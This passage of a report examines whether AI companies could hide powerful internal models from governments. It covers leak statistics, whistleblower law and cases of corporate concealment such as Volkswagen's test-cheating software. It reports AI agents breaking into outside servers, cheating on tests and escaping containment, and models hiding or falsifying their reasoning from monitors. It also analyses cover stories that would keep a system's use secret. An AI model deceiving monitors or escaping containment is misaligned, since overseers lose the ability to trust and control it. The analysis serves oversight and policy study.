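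None of these agents was trying to keep OpenAI's secrets. A company stealing from a competitor would avoid accounts named after itself and rent servers through somebody else. It would also be committing a serious crime, and any victim that kept good logs might expose it.

### Software, trading and persuasion

Software written by a hidden system is hard to recognise because released systems already write so much of everyone's software. A company that improved its products unusually fast would look well run. The security flaws a hidden system finds are a little more revealing. On 6 July OpenAI warned JFrog, the maker of the package server the agents had taken over, about the flaw they had used. But a company can give such a warning without disclosing who or what found the flaw. Sending hundreds of warnings in a month would once have attracted attention. Now there is an ordinary explanation,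 because models on the market can find flaws automatically.

A company could make money from a hidden system by selling its work while keeping the system itself. Mills reports that some people in the industry favour a similar arrangement for safety reasons, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products built on them for science, mathematics or business. If a company did this without saying which model was behind a product, customers would see only that the answers were very good.

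Trading in financial markets would draw even fewer questions. Regulators can find out who placed which orders, but a trader does not have to explain how it predicts prices. The best-known precedent is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Outsiders saw its success for three decades without learning how it made its trades.

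Trading is less useful as a way to fund AI. Medallion's profits over those years were a little more than $100 billion, or about $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in each month of the third quarter of 2026. A hidden system that matched Medallion, the most successful fund in history, would pay for about one month of that spending each year. To earn more, it would have to make larger trades, which move prices against the trader and give others in the market a reason to find out who is making them.

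People can read a persuasive message without knowing who or what wrote it. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that posted more than a thousand comments over about four months in a debating forum on Reddit. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them. A large campaign would leave patterns that platforms look for, such as many accounts created at once, but a released model or a team of paid writers could produce the same patterns. A company might do better to target a few officials or investors. If a hidden system prepared what its executives said in meetings, outsiders could observe only that the executives were persuasive.

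### How much use a secret can bear

Suppose each use of a hidden system has a chance p of exposing it. After n uses, the chance that the secret survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below half after 14 uses if p is 5%, and after 139 uses if p is 0.5%. An owner who values the secret at V should use the system only when the gain is greater than p × V. This means giving up many small gains and looking for ways to reduce p.

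In the Second World War, British and American commanders used secret intelligence while hiding its source. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England were reading much of the German radio traffic enciphered on Enigma machines, and would lose that access if the Germans understood why their plans kept failing. So commanders were supposed to have a second, believable source before they acted on a decrypt. When they knew the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the ships before attacking. The crews saw the aircraft and blamed it for the attack.

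The Germans investigated several times and always decided that Enigma was safe. They suspected spies, radar and their Italian allies instead. In February 1942 the Allies learned how much they could lose if the Germans found out. The German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read those submarines' messages for about ten months.

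The most famous story about limiting the use of decrypts is probably false. F. W. Winterbotham, an officer who had helped distribute them, wrote in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that Winston Churchill knew in advance of the German raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940 and let it happen to protect the source. Later historians, including Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, found no evidence of such a decision. The decrypts had warned of a large raid without clearly naming the city. Churchill appears to have expected an attack on London, and he turned back to London that evening.

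An AI company could use a cover story, as the British did with reconnaissance aircraft. It might credit a hidden system's discovery to its staff and a model already on sale, and it can explain more discoveries this way as the models on sale improve. The company would be more exposed than Bletchley Park, which Germany could not inspect, whereas the American government can subpoena a company on its own soil. But officials need a reason to do so, and the German inquiries suggest that people readily accept an explanation that fits their assumptions.

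Bletchley Park's successor, GCHQ, kept a discovery secret for much longer by doing very little with it. Between 1970 and 1974, three of its staff, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and much of the internet's security came to depend on them. GCHQ did not admit that it had been first until December 1997. Cocks's method stayed secret for 24 years, but GCHQ was ahead for only about four years and gained little from the lead.

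### Research on the next model

Published discoveries and break-ins are the uses most likely to expose a hidden system, because someone outside the company receives the result and has a motive to ask where it came from. Trading, codebreaking and ordinary software are less likely to expose it, since outsiders may see the effects but have an easy explanation for them. Research on the next model is the least likely to expose it. GCHQ had to choose between using its discovery and hiding it, but a company that uses a hidden system to improve its own training methods can do both, because no one else uses the result.

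Outsiders might notice that the company's released models were improving too fast, but only at the next release, and more chips, better data or a clever new employee could explain the speed. The company could hide the improvement by releasing models weaker than its best, and it could avoid using its best system on subjects where success is conspicuous. Anyone could see how much Anthropic's systems had improved between August and November because the company used them on the same mathematical problem and published both results.

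But most of the incidents that drew attention in 2026 came from research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, the agents on the German wiki were cheating on tests, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing test and training runs. None of the agents was doing anything that the company wanted to publicize or sell. An official who relied on such accidents would have learned of at least one unreleased model within days.

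Companies have strong reasons to prevent more of these incidents. On 20 July OpenAI cut its research agents off from outside networks, and it has since restored access case by case, with more monitoring. Controls that stop an agent from breaking into another company also stop it from leaving evidence there. As containment improves, governments will lose the only channel that exposed hidden research without anyone's consent.

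## What employees have leaked, and what stayed secret

A company can cut its AI agents off from outside networks, but its staff still talk to friends, former colleagues and sometimes journalists. Since 2023 the press has reported on several AI systems before their developers announced them. Outsiders can check most of those stories against what the companies later released.

A leak may reveal a system's name, what it can do, or that people inside the company think it is dangerous. Officials who learn only the name can ask about the system, but they won't know whether the matter is urgent. A warning of danger conveys urgency, but officials can easily dismiss it if they don't know what the system can do.

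### Q*, Strawberry and Orion

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back a few days later. On 22 November, Reuters' *OpenAI scientists raised alarm on AI innovation before CEO was ousted* (2023) disclosed a project called Q* ("Q-star"). Two sources said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that might threaten humanity. Q* could only solve maths problems at grade-school level, but the researchers expected much more to follow from it.

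Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. But the project was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which The Decoder read as an indirect confirmation. Futurism reported that he later conceded that OpenAI leaks.

It is unclear how long OpenAI had kept Q* secret. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had witnessed a major advance within "the last couple weeks". If he meant Q*, it became public within about three weeks, but the work may have started to succeed much earlier. There is no public sign that the government knew about Q* before Reuters did. President Biden's reporting order was three weeks old, and officials had not yet begun to enforce it.

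In July 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) revealed that Q* was now called Strawberry. An internal document described plans for models that would plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out "deep research" with the help of a "computer-using agent". Earlier that year, two people had seen demonstrations in which Q* answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. Reuters had seen the document in May, so about two months of the delay in making it public came from Reuters rather than from OpenAI's secrecy.

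This leak proved accurate. OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 on 12 September 2024 (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*). Early in 2025 it released a product called Deep Research and a web-browsing agent that ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent. A careful reader of the July story would have known about six months early where OpenAI's research was heading.

OpenAI kept Strawberry's method more secret than its plan for the project. The document did not explain how Strawberry worked, and Reuters' source called that a closely kept secret even inside the company. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that only staff admitted to the o1 project had been allowed to discuss it in shared offices. Outsiders knew about the project for almost ten months but could not tell how good the result was until they could test it.

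Some American national security officials saw Strawberry before its release because OpenAI chose to show it to them. The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds and Uses It to Develop ‘Orion’* reported in August 2024 that the company had demonstrated the technology to them that summer.

OpenAI was using Strawberry to help develop a larger model, Orion. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December, and that researchers had held a party in September to mark the end of its training. Altman dismissed the report as "fake news" (Neowin, *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model*, 2024) and "random fantasy" (The Decoder, 2024). OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it had not improved enough over GPT-4 to justify the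 name.

The Verge correctly reported that the model existed but got the launch date wrong. An official who believed Altman's denial might have doubted that the model existed, and one who trusted the excitement around the leak would have overestimated the model.

### Mythos and the November 2026 report

Claude Mythos became public knowledge through carelessness. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store. Its publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and the other at the University of Cambridge, found the files independently. Anthropic closed the store on 26 March 2026, after Fortune told it the files were exposed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic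 mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that within days the company also leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

The draft announcement among the leaked files revealed the model's name, strengths and dangers. Anthropic had written it, so readers did not have to wonder whether a source had misunderstood the technology. The company confirmed the main points the same day and said that a small group of customers was already testing the model. According to the system card Anthropic published on 7 April, staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February, 30 days before the leak.

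Senior officials probably learned little from the leak. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would be before the leak. But Fortune was relying on Axios, whose March story gives no starting date. A source told RTÉ that the company had briefed senior officials before the release.

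Other parts of the government had less information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power plants and banks, received a briefing. But according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it still could not use the model two weeks after the announcement, although more than 40 companies and organisations could.

The leak with the most sources appeared on 24 November 2026. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders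 wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The report contains no model names, test scores or dates, so outsiders can't work out how large the internal lead was. Its general claim fits the public evidence, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four days earlier. Neither company disputed that claim in its published reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

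Officials who had read Anthropic's August risk report already knew that the company used a stronger model internally. They could learn from Mills that employees at both companies feared their executives would put profit before safety, and that several thought the executives no longer appreciated the danger. This could help an investigator, because people who distrust their managers are more likely to answer questions.

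| Leak | What it revealed | Accuracy | Time from internal knowledge to publication | What it told officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, November 2023 | Name, a modest capability, alleged danger | Project real, letter disputed | Weeks or months | Possibly their first news of it |
| Strawberry, July 2024 | Name, capability, purpose | High | At least two months | Little to those who saw a demonstration that summer |
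| Orion, October 2024 | Name, launch plan | Model real, date wrong | About a month after training ended | Unknown |
| Mythos, March 2026 | Name, capability, danger | High | 30 days after internal use began | Little to senior officials, perhaps more to others |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Danger, capability in general terms | Fits public evidence, few details to check | Unknown | Mainly the fears of staff |

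### Secrets that lasted until the company spoke

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Rumours about it spread widely in between, but many were wrong. One popular chart gave it 100 trillion parameters, which Altman publicly ridiculed. A week after the release, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates wrote that he had watched the model take an advanced school biology test in September 2022 and get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. This precise evidence of a frontier capability had stayed private for six months. For the five weeks before the release, Microsoft had also been running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without telling users, though some of them guessed.

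Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech generator, stayed private from late 2022 until the company announced it in March 2024. Anthropic's Model 2 and the early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities were also private for at least a month each before the companies disclosed them in their own documents. The companies' cryptography findings stayed out of the news for months.

A whole workforce can keep a secret for some time. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they did not think the breach threatened national security. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting. Hundreds of people had known about the breach, though it was an embarrassment rather than a hidden capability.

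These secrets can be listed only because they all eventually came out. If a company used a remarkable system for a year, replaced it and never mentioned it, the system would not be on the list. Leaving out the secrets that survive makes leaks look more likely than they are. Suppose a company has ten secrets and only one leaks during a year, after six months. An analyst who knows only about the leak, and assumes it came when the probability of exposure had reached 50%, will estimate 1.39 leaks per secret per year. Counting all ten secrets gives one leak in a combined 9.5 years of secrecy, or 0.11 per year, which is about 13 times lower.

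The public record also makes governments look less informed than they are, because the news doesn't report when an employee quietly tips off a federal agency or an informant works for one.

### Grimes's model

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the survival of secrets is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, each of the N people who know a secret has a chance p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is

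L = 1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of failure was at least a half by the time of exposure. That makes φ equal to ln 2 ÷ t, and p can then be calculated from φ and N, the number of people who knew the secret. About 30,000 people knew of the NSA's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it, so p is about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate, from 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million.

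Grimes deliberately kept these estimates low by using the largest plausible number of people. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom had probably never heard of the program. He calculated that even at the lowest rate, a secret shared by more than about 2,500 people would have at least a 5% risk of exposure within five years. He concluded that keeping a secret for a long time depends more on keeping the group small than on having unusually discreet members.

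In a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when a group shrank over time, the formula lowered the probability that its secret had already leaked, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk over time, and he used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The correction did not change his results for groups of constant size. Other commenters objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one is about 60 times higher than in the others. The editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Grimes had acknowledged that using only exposed secrets might inflate the estimated leak rate, but he thought his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it.

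The formula has another weakness, which matters more for AI companies. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula gives every secret at least a 37% chance of lasting a year, even if a million people know it. For the same reason, Grimes's method can't produce a leak rate for any secret that came out in less than about eight months, such as Mythos, which came out in one month. The usual fix is to replace φ with N × p, which has no upper limit and gives nearly the same answers when it is small.

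With that change, the leaks from AI companies suggest much higher rates than Grimes's. Like him, one can assume large groups and long periods:

- If 5,000 people had known about Mythos for 30 days, p would be about 0.0017.
- If 750 people had known about Q* for six months, it would be about 0.0018.
- If 500 people had known about the 2023 break-in for 15 months, it would be about 0.0011.

These rates are roughly 270 to 450 times Grimes's lowest and five to eight times his highest. The next table gives the chance of a leak within one year. The first two columns of results use Grimes's formula, and the last uses N × p with a rate of 0.0015, near the middle of the three estimates.

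| People who know | Grimes's lowest rate | Grimes's highest rate | Rate from AI leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 11% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 51% | More than 99% |

The rate estimated from AI leaks is too high because it comes only from secrets that leaked. If the true rate were a tenth of it, 5,000 people would have a 53% chance of a leak within a year, and 500 people would have a 7% chance. So a company whose whole staff knows about a system should expect the news to get out within a year or so, while a group of 50 has a good chance of keeping it secret. For groups of several hundred, there is too little evidence to say. GPT-4's secrecy is consistent with even the higher rate, since at that rate 300 people who knew how capable it was would have had an 80% chance of keeping that private for six months.

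AI companies could be leakier than the NSA. Their employees do not go to prison for talking about a product, they change jobs often, and many know people at rival companies. Dozens of reporters also cover the companies full time. But the model treats any exposure as a complete failure of secrecy, whereas most of these leaks left outsiders unsure how capable the system was. It also assumes that people leak independently, when they often talk at the same time for the same reason, as they did during the fight over Altman's dismissal and in the weeks before Mills's report.

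### Why staff speak or stay silent

Employees of AI companies have a lot of money at stake because much of their pay is equity, a share in the company's value. Until 2024, OpenAI used this equity to keep former staff quiet. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, which helps to explain why the public had not heard of it.

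Daniel Kokotajlo, whose essay on secret AGI came out the following year, had refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Piper's story, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and let them and Kokotajlo keep their equity. In July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that his company had also used such agreements in some cases and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

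In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employee agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. Such terms would come closer to forbidding staff from telling the government what a model can do than a promise not to criticise the company would. Federal rules already prohibit contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations, but an employee who reads such a clause may not know that it is void.

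Staff also risk losing their jobs. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, according to The Information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback, and had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. Whoever is right, colleagues could see that even a small disclosure might get them fired.

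Loyalty may keep employees from leaking more than fear does. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign in November 2023 in support of Altman. Employees who believe their company is the most responsible one in the race have a reason to protect its lead. Those who speak out have usually come to doubt this. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that companies hold important non-public information about their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Six signed anonymously.

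Mills's sources spoke because their companies' models frightened them, so a company hiding a system that its staff consider safe and exciting would have less reason to fear leaks. It is unclear how many of the sources' colleagues agree with them, because two dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year on reports from AI employees. These will show how many employees go to the authorities, but not how many stay silent.

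Equity could become a weaker restraint on leaks at Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded. Staff at a private company often need its permission to sell their equity. Once the company goes public, they can usually sell after a waiting period of some months, and those who have sold have less to lose by talking.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects only a small group of AI employees who report danger. The law defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester would qualify. An engineer who trained the hidden model or used it every day probably would not, and the definition does not mention contractors.

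SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not protect them if they go to a journalist, which is how most known leaks have reached the public. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. If the company punishes them, they have to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

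Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee monthly and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This may resolve honest mistakes, but leaders also learn that someone is unhappy, and the requirement doesn't make the company tell the state.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It helps little when a company has only kept quiet about an internal model, since that is often legal. An engineer who told a federal agency about a powerful, unreported system could find that neither provision applied. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law offers no whistleblower protection.

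Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. It would cover someone who reported that executives had lied to investors about an internal model, but probably not someone who reported only that the model existed.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. A hidden model that was exceptionally good at hacking would probably meet that test. Companies could not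 make staff sign these rights away, and workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

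## How companies in other industries kept facts from regulators

Employees in older industries have also had to choose whether to report their company's secrets. Volkswagen, DuPont, 3M and Uber hid facts from officials for years. Court records, settlements and press investigations show how they did it and what exposed them.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, were about to take effect. Its engineers could not design a car that met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the official test. Regulators ran that test on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted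 up to 40 times the legal limit.

According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, an engineer warned colleagues by email in May 2006 that software for cheating emissions tests could "absolutely not be used" in the company's American diesel project. That November, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and not to get caught. Volkswagen installed the software from model year 2009 and sold about 590,000 cars with it.

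About 40 Volkswagen employees deleted documents when they expected an investigation, and German prosecutors had 37 suspects by January 2017, according to Fortune (2017). Far more people knew about the emissions cheating than the couple of software engineers whom Volkswagen's American chief executive at first blamed, as the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* recalls. Some of the employees and suspects may have learned of the software only near the end, so 40 is a rough guess at the size of the group. Even if all 40 had known for the full nine years, there would be a 57% chance that none of them talked, based on the rate estimated from leaks at AI companies.

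Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted evidence from American cars to persuade European regulators to tighten their limits. It hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. The work cost about $50,000, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

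The university published its results in March 2014, and Volkswagen then misled regulators for almost a year and a half. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests, while Volkswagen offered false technical explanations and supposed repairs. But the company needed new certificates for each model year, and the regulators threatened to withhold those for 2016. On 19 August 2015, against supervisors' instructions, an employee told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

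The EPA could have discovered the software with the same kind of road test. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's reasons for missing it: diesel cars were a very small share of the market, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and the agency relied on standard tests. Outside experts told the inspectors that there had been no clear warning sign and that people had assumed penalties and damage to a company's reputation would deter such fraud. Yet the EPA had been dealing with similar devices since 1973, and one of its early cases, in 1974, was against Volkswagen.

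In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The company says the diesel test scandal has cost it more than €30 billion in total. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison (Connor 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

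### DuPont and 3M's health data

DuPont withheld health data on PFOA from the EPA for about twenty years. PFOA is a fluorinated "forever chemical" that takes an extremely long time to break down, and DuPont had used it since 1951 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the company to report the data, because manufacturers must inform the EPA immediately when they learn of a substantial risk to health or the environment.

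In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus. By 1991 it knew that local drinking water contained more PFOA than its own safety guideline allowed. EPA (2004), which announced the agency's case against the company, said that DuPont had reported neither finding. In 1997 the agency had requested all known toxicological information about PFOA under the terms of a waste permit, but DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results.

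The EPA learned of DuPont's test results in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing residents near the plant in a class action, sent the agency copies of internal company documents he had obtained through the lawsuit. The EPA could have tested the water and residents' blood itself, but it had less reason to look without the results DuPont was withholding. The agency then took until early 2004 to confirm that the 1997 reply had been incomplete.

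The penalty was small compared with what the law seemed to allow. In a memorandum on the settlement, EPA (2013) calculates the theoretical maximum for withholding the 1981 data, at $25,000 a day and later $27,500:

(5,709 × $25,000) + (1,495 × $27,500) = $183.8 million.

In December 2005 DuPont settled this and seven other alleged violations without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the largest administrative penalty in its history, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The agency had worried that a court might count only the days within five years of its complaint, which would have left most of the twenty years of silence unpenalized and reduced the maximum for the 1981 data to $16.6 million. Even so, DuPont kept silent under a reporting law with much higher potential penalties than California now imposes on AI companies. At $25,000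 a day, a penalty under that law would reach $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, in 40 days.

3M, which made PFOA and the related chemical PFOS, kept some of its own scientists uninformed. By the 1970s it had established that such chemicals were toxic to animals and were building up in people, according to Marketplace's *A scientist’s struggle to find the truth behind 3M’s “forever chemicals” problem*. In 1979 its executives consulted an outside toxicologist but told him only part of what they knew, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024). In 1997 a manager asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had been at 3M for about a year, to test human blood for the chemicals. The company had not told her what it already knew about them. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) describes how she found them and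 how her bosses then halted her work.

In 1975 Donald Taves, a scientist at the University of Rochester, and a colleague found fluorinated compounds in samples from blood banks and asked 3M about a possible source. 3M's staff claimed not to know. The EPA could have repeated the blood tests, but it would have had difficulty identifying the exact chemical without 3M's help.

3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in human blood. In 1999 it agreed to audit its compliance with the chemicals law and disclose violations, and in 2006 it paid $1.5 million for them, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). Much of the remaining history came out through lawsuits. Minnesota sued 3M in 2010, settled for $850 million in 2018, and then published many of the company's internal documents. In 2023 3M agreed to pay about $10.3 billion to settle claims by public water systems. Nobody has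 published a reliable count of how many people at either company knew about the health data.

### Uber's Greyball

Uber, the ride-hailing company, started operating in some cities before it had permission. Local officials ordered rides through its app to catch drivers breaking the rules. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify these officials and show them a false version of the app, with imaginary cars or none. If an official still booked a ride, the driver might cancel.

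Mike Isaac revealed Uber's Greyball tool in the New York Times on 3 March 2017, using documents and accounts from four current and former employees. To identify officials, Uber had looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, checked whether their credit cards belonged to institutions such as police credit unions, and searched social media for their names. It had also looked up which cheap phones were sold locally, because officials bought them for stings. At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, and the company's lawyers had approved it. Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who broke its terms of service, including some who meant them harm. Within a week of the article, Uber promised to stop using the tool against officials.

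Greyball had been in use since about 2014, so the secret lasted between two and three years. Portland's transport bureau later found that in December 2014 alone, Uber had used it against 16 officials and refused 29 ride requests. The officials could have exposed it by comparing the app on one of their own phones with the app on a resident's phone in the same street. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 2017, but no charges over Greyball have become public, and Uber appears to have paid no fine for it.

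| Company | People who knew | Duration | What ended the secrecy | What officials could have checked | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Roughly 40 | 9 years, about 7 of them with cars on sale | Outside road tests, then one employee | Emissions on the road | More than €30 billion in total |
| DuPont | Unknown | About 20 years | A lawsuit by residents | Water and blood near the plant | $16.5 million to settle with the EPA, plus lawsuits |
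| 3M | Unknown | About 20 years | Its own disclosure, then lawsuits | Blood-bank samples | $1.5 million to the EPA, plus billions in lawsuits |
| Uber | At least 50 | 2 to 3 years | Employees told a newspaper | The app on two phones | No known fine |

Routine government checks did not uncover any of these secrets. Officials needed an outsider's measurements, documents from a lawsuit, or help from someone inside the company.

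### Cars on the road and models in the building

The researchers in West Virginia could test a Volkswagen because the company sold it to the public, but outsiders cannot test an AI model that never leaves its developer. Lawsuits are also less likely to expose such a model. Bilott could demand DuPont's documents because his clients' water was contaminated, whereas a model that only does research harms nobody outside the company unless its agents escape. Exposure would therefore depend mainly on employees, which makes Greyball the closest of these comparisons. It suggests that a secret shared by about 50 people can last longer than the few months when an internal lead is most valuable.

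Volkswagen also had to keep answering regulators' questions because it needed their certification to sell next year's cars, whereas an AI company needs no certificate for a model it does not sell. Volkswagen still delayed its admission for about 17 months after the road tests, roughly ten times the seven weeks documented for Anthropic's Model 2. If an AI company could mislead officials for even a quarter of those 17 months, a hidden system might finish its most important work before they got a truthful answer.

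In other ways an AI company is more exposed. Few people were measuring car exhaust on American roads before 2014, but reporters, rivals and outside researchers all study the leading AI developers. Government testers already work with some of their models. A developer also depends on a few chipmakers and cloud companies, which keep records of the chips and computing power it uses.

Suppliers are not always good witnesses, though. IAV, a German engineering company, helped design Volkswagen's software and agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. Amazon and Google have a milder conflict of interest with Anthropic, since they invest in it and supply it with computing power. They would have something to lose by reporting it to the government.

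The law changes employees' motives too. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were helping to deceive regulators. This gave them a reason to report the scheme, but the risk of prison gave those already involved a reason to keep quiet. Staff at an AI company that lawfully says nothing about an internal model would have less to confess and might see less to report. The company could also announce the model at any time without admitting to a crime.

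### The secrets that never came out

Like the known leaks from AI companies, these four cases are on record only because the secrecy failed. They show that dozens of people can keep a secret for years, but not how often concealment succeeds. Deceptions that officials catch within a month also rarely become famous, so well-known scandals probably last longer than most failed attempts.

Car emissions are an unusual case because officials later searched for concealment they had missed. After 2015 the EPA added road tests and unpredictable laboratory tests, and by January 2017 it had accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in its diesel vehicles. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* reports that tests by Germany, France and Britain found similar software in many diesel models sold in Europe, where regulators did not consider it illegal at the time. Before the road tests in West Virginia,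 a count of known cases would have missed nearly all of this. No government has made a comparable search of AI companies' internal systems, so the lack of a proven case of concealment is weak evidence that none has happened.

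## Government testers, cleared staff and informants inside AI companies

The EPA missed Volkswagen's software because it relied on standard tests that the company could anticipate. Officials who test AI models are in a weaker position, because the developer also decides which models they see. But a government can learn about a developer's models without waiting for a legal filing, a leak or an accident if its own people work with those models or know the staff who do. The United States has had official testers since 2024, and its intelligence agencies may know more about unreleased models than the public had assumed.

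### From voluntary tests to a classified benchmark

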